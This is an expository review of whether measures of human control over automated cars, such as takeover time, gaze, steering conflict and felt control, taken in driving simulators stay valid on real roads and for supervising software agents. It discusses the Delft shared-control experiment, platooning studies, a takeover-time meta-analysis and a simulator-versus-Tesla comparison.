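# Do simulator measures of human control hold in deployed automated systems?

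## What control measures are, and what it means for one to hold outside the laboratory

Many automated systems need a person to watch over them. A car steers itself along a motorway while the driver stays ready to take the wheel. A software agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, writes and runs code while its user approves or refuses some of the steps. Researchers have tried to measure whether the person watching really controls the system, so far mostly for cars and mostly in driving simulators. They time how fast people take over, record where they look and how hard they push against the steering, and ask them how much control they felt they had. A control measure is any such indicator, behavioural or self-reported, that someone takes as evidence of how far a person controls an automated system.

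A simulator session usually lasts an hour or two and usually includes a problem, whereas people use a deployed system for months, mostly without incident, and have other things to attend to. A reaction time or rating from a simulator may therefore not mean the same thing in deployment. Measures of how drivers grip the wheel or watch the road don't apply to someone supervising a software agent.

### Meaningful human control

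Much of this research takes its idea of control from a philosophical theory called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine might kill and leave nobody properly responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) start from the version by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour and effects to be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with the system and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

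Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes. A system under meaningful human control should respond to people's reasons in the same way. Tracing fails if, for example, the only person supervising an automated vehicle does not understand the traffic rules.

This notion of control is unusual because it does not require anyone to operate anything. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) stress in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that designers and policymakers can count as controllers even though they never touch the wheel. Conversely, a person can be "in the loop" in the technical sense, and legally liable for the outcome, but unable to steer the system where they want it to go.

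Neither condition is easy to build into a machine or to test, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from them:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a set of situations in which it both can and ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of each other, of the task and of the surroundings.
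3. The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Looking forward, whoever makes a morally loaded decision should know that they are responsible for it. Looking backward, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome.

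A person can have authority over an automated system without the ability to control it. A driver may have the final say over a highly automated car but be unable to exercise that authority, having lost track of the traffic or grown rusty at driving. A manager who signs off an AI's hiring recommendations without examining them is in a similar position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule of thumb that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. Most control measures are meant to test whether the person had the ability.

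### The usual measures

A driver's duties depend on the level of automation. The standard scale comes from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch for hazards and supervise at all times. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task and the driver may stop supervising, but must respond when the car asks them to take over. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) sets out the full definitions.

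The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 affects what a response time includes. At Level 3, a request to intervene gives researchers an obvious point to start timing the driver's response. A Level 2 system may fail without warning, and researchers then have to start timing at the failure, so the measured time also includes how long the driver takes to notice the failure.

| Measure | What it records | What researchers take it to show |
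|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Time from a request or a failure to the driver's resumption of control | Readiness and ability to step in |
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time to impact, during an event, if both road users had kept their course and speed | How critical the situation became before it resolved |
| Steering conflict | Opposing forces from driver and automation on the steering wheel | Disagreement about where the car should go |
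| Gaze | Where the driver looks and for how long | Attention to the road, and so supervision |
| Hands on wheel | Contact with the wheel, or a slight turning force on it | Physical readiness to steer |
| Rating of felt control | Agreement with a statement about having had sufficient control | The driver's sense of being able to determine what the car does |
| Rating of felt responsibility | Agreement with a statement about having felt responsible for the driving | Awareness of one's own responsibility |

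The names in the left-hand column leave out many choices about how to measure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a study at Delft University of Technology, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured the time from when the automation's steering force began to change sharply to the driver's first detectable response. They defined that response differently for each of the two steering modes. When driver and car steered together, it was the moment their forces first opposed each other; when they took turns, it was the moment the driver's push switched the automation off. Another researcher could reasonably keep timing until the car was back on a safe course, and would get a longer time under the same name.

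Ratings involve similar choices. A driver who reports feeling "responsible" may mean that they behaved responsibly, that the job was theirs, or that they caused what happened. George and colleagues knew this but asked only one question about responsibility after each drive, because several might have confused people. They left the rest to open questions at the end.

Good results on every measure in the table would establish only part of what the theory's four properties require. Steering conflict bears on whether driver and car have compatible representations. Takeover time, time to collision and felt control bear on ability, and felt responsibility bears on the forward half of the link between actions and responsible people. No measure covers whether anyone has defined the moral design domain, or whether an investigator could later find the decisions behind a crash. The measures also concern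 only the person in the driver's seat, although the theory includes designers and regulators.

### Two meanings of ecological validity

The usual complaint about simulator results is that they lack ecological validity. The term has had two distinct meanings, and the older one is more useful here.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. He thought that people and animals infer distant objects from cues, such as an image on the retina, rather than perceiving them directly. A cue's ecological validity is the weight it should get in that inference. This is the correlation between the cue and the property of the world it stands for or, when there are several cues, its weight in a regression that predicts the property. A dark sky is a strong cue for rain in some climates and a weak one in others, even if it looks the same, because the weight depends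 on the environment as much as on the cue.

A control measure is a cue, an observable sign from which researchers infer control because they can't observe it directly. For example, a researcher sees that a driver's eyes are on the road and infers that the driver would notice a hazard and act on it. That inference is only as reliable as the correlation between where drivers look and how they respond to hazards in a particular environment, and the correlation could be strong in a simulator but weak on a real commute.

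Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his advice on how to run experiments. Researchers already try to sample people who represent the population they care about, and he wanted them to sample situations as well, from a target environment specified in advance. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) gives the underlying rule that one may generalise only to circumstances one has sampled. Hardly any takeover experiment could meet that standard. If failures are rare on the road, a representative sample of drives would consist almost entirely of drives in which nothing happens, and would yield few or no takeover times. Staging failures is a sensible response, but it means that the experimenter chooses how often they occur in the study.

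Later writers merged the two ideas, using "ecological validity" to mean roughly that an experiment resembles the real world and that its results therefore apply there. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object that there is no agreed way to define ecological validity in this sense or to determine how much of it a study has. Researchers call experiments natural or artificial, simple or complex, but seldom explain what they mean by these terms. A similar dispute arose at the end of the nineteenth century, when Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes, arguing that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills "simply names them unnatural" without identifying anything concretely wrong with the set-up.

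Complexity is no better a criterion, because it depends on the observer. Holleman and colleagues give the example of striped test patches, which vision scientists use because they can describe them with mathematical precision. The patches are simple to the scientist in that respect, but a participant in a scanner sees blurry, zebra-like circles that are very dull. Holleman and colleagues also quote a broader objection from Hammond: "There is, of course, no such thing as a 'real-world.'" Nobody has specified what properties the "real world" has, so researchers cannot generalise their findings to it. Holleman and colleagues propose describing the particular context of interest instead. They would rather have separate accounts of how people attend to each other while baking a cake, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room than one account of "real-world" attention.

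Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both the original and the later usage, and connects them by arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reasonably argues that ideas evolve and that fidelity to an original definition is not a virtue in itself. It also complains that researchers treat the term as a box to tick for their own work and use it to attack other people's.

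The demand for specificity seems right, and it matters more than the dispute over the word. The ecological validity of a control measure is best understood as how far the measure keeps its meaning in the setting it is supposed to describe, and somebody has to name that setting. "On the road" is too vague. "A driver in the sixth month with a Level 2 car, on a familiar route, with a phone within reach" is specific enough to check a measure against. By this definition, a simulator is not automatically the worse place to work. It may well be adequate for measuring how fast an alert driver can physically respond to an alarm, but it may not be adequate for measuring whether drivers are alert.

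### Absolute and relative validity

Driving researchers use a more practical vocabulary, developed largely from Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). Physical validity is how closely the simulator reproduces the car's controls, layout and motion. Behavioural validity is how closely people's driving in the simulator matches their driving on the road. Greater physical validity does not guarantee greater behavioural validity. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which participants performed better, or found the drive more realistic, when the simulator reproduced only 60 to 70 per cent of the real sideways motion than when it reproduced all of it.

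Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the measure takes the same value there as on the road, and relative validity if the differences between conditions go in the same direction but the values differ. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) give the hypothetical example of drivers who are suddenly blindfolded. They may brake both in the simulator and on the road, which would show relative validity, but with different force, which would rule out absolute validity.

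Blaauw's results show why one should assess the validity of each measure rather than of a simulator as a whole. He compared experienced and inexperienced drivers on straight roads, in a simulator without motion and in an instrumented car. Speed control had good absolute and relative validity. Lane-keeping had only relative validity, because the drivers could not feel the car move sideways. The simulator also separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than the real car did, so a simulator may exaggerate a difference even when it gets the direction right.

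Sources differ on what relative validity requires. Blaauw asked for the same order and direction of differences. Klüver and colleagues, following several others, also require the differences to be the same size. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* requires only that the results look similar after scaling.

The choice can decide the verdict. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* includes a test in which people followed another car after taking a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Their average delay in reacting to the lead car's changes of speed was as follows:

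| Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 2.75 s | 3.70 s | 3.20 s |
| In the simulator | 2.29 s | 2.41 s | 2.73 s |

The simulator did not show absolute validity, because people reacted faster in it than on the road in every condition, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Whether it showed relative validity depends on how the term is defined. Both doses slowed people down in both settings, so the direction of the effect was the same. The order of the doses was different, with the smaller dose having the larger effect on the road and the larger dose having the larger effect in the simulator. The size of the effect was similar only for the 20 mg dose, which added almost the same delay in each setting (0.45 and 0.44 seconds). The 10 mg dose added 0.95 seconds on the road and 0.12 seconds in the simulator.

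A statistical test on a small sample found no significant difference in the drug's effect between the settings (p = 0.40). I would be wary of treating that result as support for relative validity even if the sample were large.

 Failing to detect a difference is not the same as showing that there is none.

The kind of validity a study needs depends on how its results will be used. Klüver and colleagues note that relative validity is usually enough for comparing conditions, such as two warning designs, but absolute validity is needed when the value itself matters. Their example is takeover time. A manufacturer deciding how many seconds of warning to give cannot rely on a value that is only proportional to the true one. Simulators achieve relative validity much more often than absolute validity. Knapper and colleagues list 16 earlier studies of driving speed, and by their reading 11 support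 relative validity, while only one supports absolute validity without qualification. They add that, strictly, researchers would have to validate every task on every simulator separately, which would remove most of the savings and safety that make simulators attractive.

### Four ways a measure can fail to transfer

A control measure can lose its meaning in four ways when it is moved from one setting to another. Blaauw's distinction covers two of them, Brunswik's idea of a cue adds a third, and the move from cars to software adds a fourth.

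The absolute value of a measure can change between the simulator and the road. Drivers who take over in two seconds in a simulator might need four in their own cars. If all drivers take longer by about the same amount, a comparison between two warning designs still holds, but a rule that allows drivers three seconds would give them too little time.

The ranking of people or designs can change, which is more serious because most experiments are run to compare them. Klüver and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Reed and Green in which drivers carried out a phone task. In the simulator, drivers over 60 wandered more within their lane than drivers in their twenties, but on the road there was no such age difference.

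A measure can also keep its level and its rankings while its link to actual control weakens. Suppose drivers look at the road 80 per cent of the time both in a simulator and after six months with their own car. In the simulator they expect something to go wrong, so they watch for trouble when they look. After six months without incident, a driver may look at the road while thinking about something else. The gaze data would be almost identical in the two settings, but in the drivers' own cars they would no longer separate those who would step in from those who would not. Incentives can have the same effect. If a car sounds an alarm whenever the driver's hands leave the wheel, people will keep a hand there whether or not they are paying attention.

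Finally, what the measure records may not exist in the new setting. Steering conflict, for example, requires a wheel that both the driver and the automation can turn, and someone supervising a software agent has no wheel. How often they refuse the agent's requests could serve as a substitute, but it would be a new measure that needs its own evidence.

These failures call for different checks. Researchers can detect a shifted level or a changed ranking by taking the same measure in both settings. A weakened link between the measure and actual control is harder to detect, because researchers need to know, independently of the measure, whether the person could have controlled the system, and situations that would show this are rare in ordinary use. A separate question is whether an indicator captures control at all, even in the simulator where researchers first used it.

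## Simulator experiments that measure human control

George and colleagues tested whether two indicators of a driver's control over a partially automated car agree when taken from the same drive, as they should if both capture control. They recorded what drivers did when the car steered towards a collision and asked them after each drive how much control they had felt. Most of the predicted links between drivers' actions and their answers did not appear, and one ran in the opposite direction.

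### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

George and colleagues recruited 24 students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36, to drive in a fixed-base simulator, which does not move. The drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and noise-cancelling headphones, and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept itself at 50 km/h and the pedals did nothing. Other traffic on the two-lane country road travelled at 40 km/h, so the drivers had to keep pulling out into the opposite lane to overtake. They had nine vehicles to pass and five coming towards them in about 1.4 km.

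The automation steered along a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and it shared the wheel with the driver in one of two ways. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, and the driver keeps correcting the automation. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation lets go when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton-metres of turning force, which is very little, and gradually takes the wheel back once the driver has eased off for more than a second. The researchers kept both versions basic, without the warning sounds that a more developed traded system might have, because they wanted to give drivers two clearly different experiences.

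After four practice drives and one drive with fully manual steering, each person did eight automated drives of about 103 seconds, four in each mode, in random order. Every automated drive contained a silent failure, which is an automation error without warning. The car's recorded path crossed a motorcyclist's, as if the car had not detected the motorcycle, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. A second motorcyclist was never in danger, and the position of the threatened one changed from drive to drive.

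The researchers started timing a driver's reaction when the automation's turning force began changing faster than 0.18 newton-metres per second, the first sign of the swerve. To measure steering conflict, they multiplied the driver's force by the automation's force. The product is negative when the two forces oppose each other, so the researchers reversed its sign. They ignored forces below a threshold and averaged the result over the whole drive.

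After each automated drive, people rated seven statements from 1 to 10 about whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car were working together, and how responsible, safe and trusting they felt. A regression then predicted each rating from the control mode and all the behavioural measures together, with a separate baseline for each driver. It therefore tested for a link between reaction time and felt control while adjusting for how hard the driver had steered and how close the car had come to the motorcycle.

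### What drivers did and what they felt

Four of the eight predictions about the two modes held. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster (by 1.33 standard deviations), took over more often (1.37), needed less peak force (0.57) and kept a longer minimum time to collision (0.35). The modes did not differ detectably in steering conflict, how often drivers reversed the wheel, how smooth the drive was or how far the car strayed from its recorded path.

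The two largest differences, in reaction time and takeovers, depend partly on definitions that varied between modes. Reaction time had a different end point in each mode. The researchers counted a takeover in shared control whenever the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, but in traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off. Peak force and time to collision have the same definition in both modes, so they are better evidence that shared control helped, though they favour it by much less.

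The fifteen predictions about ratings did worse, and only one held. As predicted, drivers felt less understood by the car when there was more steering conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). But the car could not understand drivers, since it followed the same kind of recorded path for everyone and did not adapt. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. This weakens the rating as evidence that driver and car have compatible representations of each other, because a manufacturer might be able to raise the score just by softening the steering.

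Five of the fifteen predictions concerned the feeling of having sufficient control, and none of them held:

| Behavioural measure | Predicted link with felt control | Slope found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Negative | 0.24 | 0.014 |
| Maximum steering force | Negative | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Steering reversals | Negative | −0.18 | 0.086 |
| Jerkiness of the drive | Negative | −0.15 | 0.083 |
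| Minimum time to collision | Positive | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The results for steering reversals and jerkiness were in the direction the researchers expected, and a larger sample might have confirmed them. The last row is more troubling because, if felt control reflected actual control, drivers who had nearly hit the motorcyclist should have felt less in control than those who had passed it with room to spare, and the study found no sign of this. Reaction time was significantly linked to felt control, but the link was positive, so drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control.

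### Why slower drivers might feel more in control

George and colleagues first consider complacency, where drivers who feel in control relax and so react late. They think the comparison between modes counts against this, because shared control had higher ratings of felt control and faster reactions. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the regression already adjusted for mode and so linked felt control to reaction time among drives in the same mode. Drivers could react faster under shared control overall and still, within each mode, react later on the drives where they felt most in control.

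Another possible explanation is the size of the correction. A driver who reacts late has to steer hard, when a small turn of the wheel may have been enough earlier, and steering hard may give a stronger sense of having done something. If so, people who pushed the wheel harder should report more control, but the table shows no such link. This check is rough because the hardest push of a drive may have come during an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

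George and colleagues also point to research on the sense of agency, the experience of causing things through one's own actions. People tend to perceive their own actions as smaller than they are, so they may barely notice a quick, slight correction. They also tend to perceive the delay between an action and its effect as shorter than it was. Either tendency could distort a rating of control, but the experiment measured neither.

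The reaction-time result may also be due to chance. Fifteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce 0.75 significant results on average, even if no behaviour were related to any rating. A strict correction divides the threshold by fifteen, to 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood passes that test, but the reaction-time result does not, so it would be unwise to build a theory on the latter. Even so, these data do not support treating quick reactions and felt control as signs of the same thing.

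### Thirty-five failures an hour

The automation failed once every 103 seconds, or about 35 times per hour of automated driving. Each driver met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, within a session of about 90 minutes. Drivers also knew from the instructions that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and that they had to intervene "when it behaves unsafely". After two or three drives, they had good reason to expect a dangerous moment in the next one. With a headset and headphones on, they had little else to attend to. The reaction times therefore come from people who were waiting for something to go wrong. Studies of other monitoring work suggest that people watch differently when problems are rare, a condition this experiment did not test.

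The driver was also always right to intervene. In ordinary use, the car is sometimes right when the driver is wrong, for example when it has detected a vehicle in the blind spot. Good control then includes leaving the automation alone, which reaction times don't measure. George and colleagues suggest experiments on such cases as a next step.

George and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody in a simulator is in danger, so people may take more risks than they would on the road and feel safer doing it. The drivers controlled only the steering. The sample was small and came from one university, and many participants had little experience of automated cars. A short experiment cannot show how people adapt over days of use. Above all, a driver can report feeling in control without having much ability to affect the outcome. George and colleagues therefore present their results as preliminary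 evidence for an evaluation method and do not claim that they generalise to drivers in general.

The ratings of responsibility may not last beyond such a short exposure. They were fairly high in both modes, and George and colleagues suggest that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel so. But in the written answers at the end, one participant attributed the feeling to distrust of a system they were driving for the first time. Others said they felt less responsible on a straight, monotonous road or in light traffic. Someone who commutes in such a car gets used to it, and much of the driving is monotonous.

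### Drivers with almost nothing to do

Daniël Heikoop, a psychologist who also worked at Delft, studied people with far less to do. In *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* (2017), 22 people each sat through three 40-minute simulator runs in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that travel close together. The speed was constant, and only the instructions changed between runs. People only had to monitor the road in one run, could do whatever they liked in another, and had to detect red cars in the third. According to Research Outreach, people were told in all three runs to watch the road and intervene if needed.

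The researchers used heart rate as a sign of stress, heart rate variability as a sign of workload, and the percentage of time the eyes were closed as a sign of inattention. Takeover time was not one of the main measures. In his doctoral thesis, *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*, Heikoop (2017) argues that such measures might be relevant to control because a driver's psychological state probably determines how well they take over, and this in turn determines the risk of a crash. His model of driver psychology covers only the psychological states, not takeover performance or crash risk.

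People detected 94.7 per cent of the red cars and gave false alarms only 0.8 per cent of the time. *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* concludes that people can stay attentive through a long automated drive, in contrast to older literature that describes humans as poor monitors. In questionnaires, they rated the run with free choice less distressing than the other two. The heart-rhythm measure also differed between free choice and the detection task. Average heart rate fell markedly from the first run to the third, regardless of task order.

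The high detection rate shows only that people can find a target when told exactly what to look for. A failing automated system may give no distinctive sign until the car starts to drift. Control also requires responding in time once a problem is noticed. According to Heikoop's thesis, the gap to the vehicle ahead in a platoon can be as short as 0.3 seconds, which is less than human reaction time, so even a perfectly attentive driver could see that vehicle brake and react too late.

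Heart rate is even harder to interpret. A fall over three runs could mean that people were getting bored, or that they were getting used to the simulator and the electrodes. Boredom might make them worse at taking over and familiarity might not, but heart rate could fall the same way in either case.

Research Outreach also reports that half of the participants, when free to do anything, chose to look for red cars to stay attentive. Each participant did all three runs in a varied order, so some had probably just spent 40 minutes looking for red cars as instructed. Many drivers seem unlikely to do this on their own commute.

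A later experiment, *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, tested 33 people in three runs of the same length with different levels of mental demand. At the highest level, they had to keep recalling the letter they had heard two letters earlier. Research Outreach warns in its summary of the experiment that verbal tasks may help drivers resist fatigue without making them aware of the traffic around them. If that is right, measuring alertness is not enough to show that a driver knows what is happening on the road.

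### What changes takeover time

Researchers have studied takeover time much more than felt control or heart rate. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They counted braking, steering or pressing a button as taking over. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Because they vary so widely, a takeover time is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured.

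To find out which conditions matter, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where the rest of the set-up stayed fixed:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Experiments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
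| Traffic rather than no traffic | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task without a handheld device, rather than no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Request by sound, rather than by visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

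They also looked at correlations across all the experiments and fitted a regression that combined both kinds of comparison. The main findings held under all three methods. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a later review of 36 simulator experiments that found a similar pattern. In that review, urgency, other activities and the complexity of the situation affected both how quickly people took over and how well they then controlled the car.

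Practice changes takeover time by one second, which is more than a third of the overall mean. In the study by George and colleagues, 24 drivers met eight failures each, so only 24 of the 192 failures were a driver's first in the main experiment. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis (92 of 129) also put the same people through several conditions. A car owner whose system fails once a year is much closer to the first takeover than to the eighth, and would probably also lack the half-second advantage of seeing the event coming.

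Takeover time is also hard to interpret because the same time could come from a driver in full control or from one who was barely coping. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing the ability to intervene quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with ten seconds to respond may sensibly check the mirrors and settle into the seat before taking the wheel. A very fast response may be panicked, and some experiments found hard braking or steering when time was short.

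This suggests another explanation for the Delft result: drivers who reacted slowly and felt in control may have seen the motorcyclist, judged that there was no hurry, and waited. Nobody has tested this. If this were true, reaction time in that experiment would partly measure confidence, some of which might be justified.

The pooled data are limited as evidence about real cars. Experimenters generally excluded drivers who never responded from the averages, although those drivers most clearly lacked control. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, and Zhang and colleagues say that their averages cannot support a general rule about how much warning is safe. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions with no takeover request, so the data provide little evidence about partially automated cars that fail without warning.

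Nearly all of the 129 experiments used simulators, and just five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality in their regression, but they put real cars in the same category as simulators with moving platforms. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how takeover times on the road compare with those in a simulator.

### Advice on designing these experiments

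*How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* (Hock, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) gives practical advice for such experiments. It repeats a common criticism that simulators of hazardous situations let researchers measure performance (what people can do) but not behaviour (what they choose to do). Takeover time in an experiment with frequent, expected failures mostly measures performance. Whether a person has control in daily use depends heavily on behaviour, such as whether they look up from a phone.

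Financial penalties are one way to narrow this gap. Hock and colleagues recommend reducing participants' earnings for crashes and traffic violations, since a simulated crash can't injure them. In one experiment they describe, people earned up to €9 if they drove manually as fast as the rules and traffic allowed, and €6 if they left the slower automation on throughout. In the Delft study, everyone received a €10 voucher on completing it, so colliding with the motorcyclist did not reduce their payment. But penalties also give people a reason to try their hardest for an hour, which may make the experiment more a test of ability and less like a routine drive, when people are only half attentive.

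The advice on training involves a similar trade-off. Hock and colleagues recommend that participants practise every way of taking over and, if possible, meet each situation at least once before the measured drives. Otherwise people will still be learning the system during those drives, or switching it off out of curiosity. This training makes comparisons between designs cleaner but removes the surprise of a first failure. Researchers who want to study that surprise would need to give up some of the training. They could then use only the first event from each person, so they would need many more participants.

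Hock and colleagues advise describing what the system can and cannot do, without technical details that participants may interpret differently. They say researchers studying trust should not introduce the system as flawless. They leave each researcher to decide whether to demonstrate a failure beforehand, because seeing one can change people's trust even when they know it was staged. They have also observed that trust recovers quickly after a failure in a simulator, whereas a failure in a real car might worry its driver for a long time. A simulator study may therefore underestimate how much one failure changes the way people supervise the system.

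The choice of participants also affects the results. People who sign up because an advertisement promised automated driving may be unwilling to switch it off. Most participants have never used such a system, so their behaviour is a first reaction to it. Hock and colleagues cite estimates that simulator sickness makes between 5 and 30 per cent of participants too ill to finish, and the problem is worse in simulators that do not move.

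### What these designs can establish

Simulator experiments have the strength of letting researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. George and colleagues gave the same drivers both control modes, in random order, on the same road and with the same kind of failure. This design provides good evidence that the mode caused the differences in peak steering force and time to collision, at least for these two basic versions and drivers like these. The within-experiment comparisons by Zhang and colleagues support causal claims in the same way, and each draws on several experiments. Bazilinskyy and colleagues add that simulators let researchers stage dangerous events safely and try out technology that does not exist yet.

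The evidence for links between measures is weaker because the researchers assigned drivers to a control mode but only measured their reaction times and feelings of control. When reaction time and feeling of control are correlated, either might influence the other, or something else, such as a driver's general confidence, might influence both. Anyone who infers control from an indicator relies on this kind of link.

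These experiments also cannot show how often a driver would be ready to take over, because the experimenter decides when the failure comes, what the driver has heard about it and whether a phone is within reach. Each of those choices affects the result, and could even change which of two control designs performs better. Shared control performed better when failures came every 103 seconds. It requires the driver to keep correcting the automation, which on a long, uneventful journey may keep people involved or may tire them until they stop making corrections. An experiment that uses only one failure rate cannot show which would happen.

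## The same measures in simulators, on test tracks and on roads

Few studies of automated driving have taken the same measure in both a simulator and a real car. Albers (2024), in *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, calls such studies scarce and discusses only two earlier ones.

Researchers who move an experiment from a simulator to a road usually also change how often something goes wrong, who is driving or what the driver expects. Each of these can vary separately from the setting. People often rank research settings by authenticity, with simulators near the bottom, test tracks above them and real traffic higher still, but that ranking covers only where the study takes place.

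### Taking back control on a motorway

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, timed people switching between automated and manual driving, 26 in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla Model S on English motorways. The simulator was a complete, stationary Jaguar cab facing a projected motorway. The Tesla drivers used Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's supervision. An iPad beside the Tesla's instrument panel showed the same requests as the simulator's display, and in both settings a computer-generated voice said "please resume control" or "automation available". A safety driver sat in the Tesla's passenger seat, ready to prompt the driver or press an emergency stop button.

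A request came every 30 to 45 seconds. The motorway drive took about 20 minutes, so each driver received roughly 24 requests, half of them to take over. The researchers made the requests this frequent partly to reduce the effects of novelty. None was urgent, and drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. The researchers wanted to study ordinary handovers, such as those before a car leaves the motorway.

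| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest time to resume control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest time to hand control to the car | 23.88 s | 25.16 s |

Drivers resumed control about a second and a half faster on the road than in the simulator. The difference was statistically significant, so the simulator did not have absolute validity for this measure. In both settings, a few people took much longer than the median. Eriksson and colleagues therefore advise designers to plan for drivers from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead of the average driver.

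People may have been faster on the road because they sensed real danger, but the controls and the drivers' experience also differed. Simulator drivers could switch the automation off only by pressing a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the dashboard, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. The road drivers had also taken extended training for insurance purposes, so they had used systems such as adaptive cruise control before. The simulator drivers had no experience of driver assistance.

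Eriksson and colleagues think the driving environment explains most of the gap. They point to two earlier comparisons in which drivers also did in-car tasks faster on the road, by a similar margin, and argue that drivers are well used to pressing dashboard buttons. This is weak support, because the earlier comparisons involved different tasks and two gaps of similar size can have different causes. If the brake pedal had also switched off the automation in the simulator, one rival explanation would have been much less plausible.

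The researchers give less attention to another difference in their discussion. For safety, they told the road drivers to keep track of whether Autopilot was engaged. Drivers who are checking the car's displays for this will probably notice a request on a screen beside those displays sooner. The timing methods also differed. The simulator recorded when the driver completed the action, while the researchers took the Tesla times from a video of the car's mode indicator.

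### A correlation between two sorted lists

Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the simulator has strong relative validity. Their main evidence is that simulator and road times correlate at 0.97 for resuming control and 0.96 for handing control to the car. These correlations can't show that people who are slow in the simulator are also slow on the road, because nobody drove in both.

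The researchers matched each of the 12 road drivers with a simulator driver of the same gender and of similar age and driving experience. They removed observations at random until both drivers in each pair had the same number, then put the times into one list per setting. They sorted both lists from shortest to longest and correlated them.

An invented example shows how much the sorting matters. Suppose four drivers take 3, 4, 5 and 8 seconds in a simulator and, listed in the same order, 4, 2, 6 and 3 seconds on the road. The slowest driver in the simulator is the second fastest on the road. We calculate the correlation by multiplying each driver's deviation from the simulator mean by their deviation from the road mean, adding the products, and dividing by a number that depends only on how spread out each set of times is. The products add up to −1 and the divisor is 11.07, so the correlation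 is −0.09. In this example, a driver's simulator time is almost no help in predicting their road time.

Sorting the road times into 2, 3, 4 and 6 and setting them against 3, 4, 5 and 8 changes only which numbers are paired. The divisor stays the same, but the products now add up to 11, so the correlation is 0.99.

Two lists sorted in the same direction can never have a negative correlation. Response-time distributions also tend to have a similar shape everywhere, with many short values and a few very long ones, so a high correlation between sorted lists is almost guaranteed. The reported p-value (below 0.0001) means little, because the usual calculation assumes independent pairs and sorting makes the pairs dependent.

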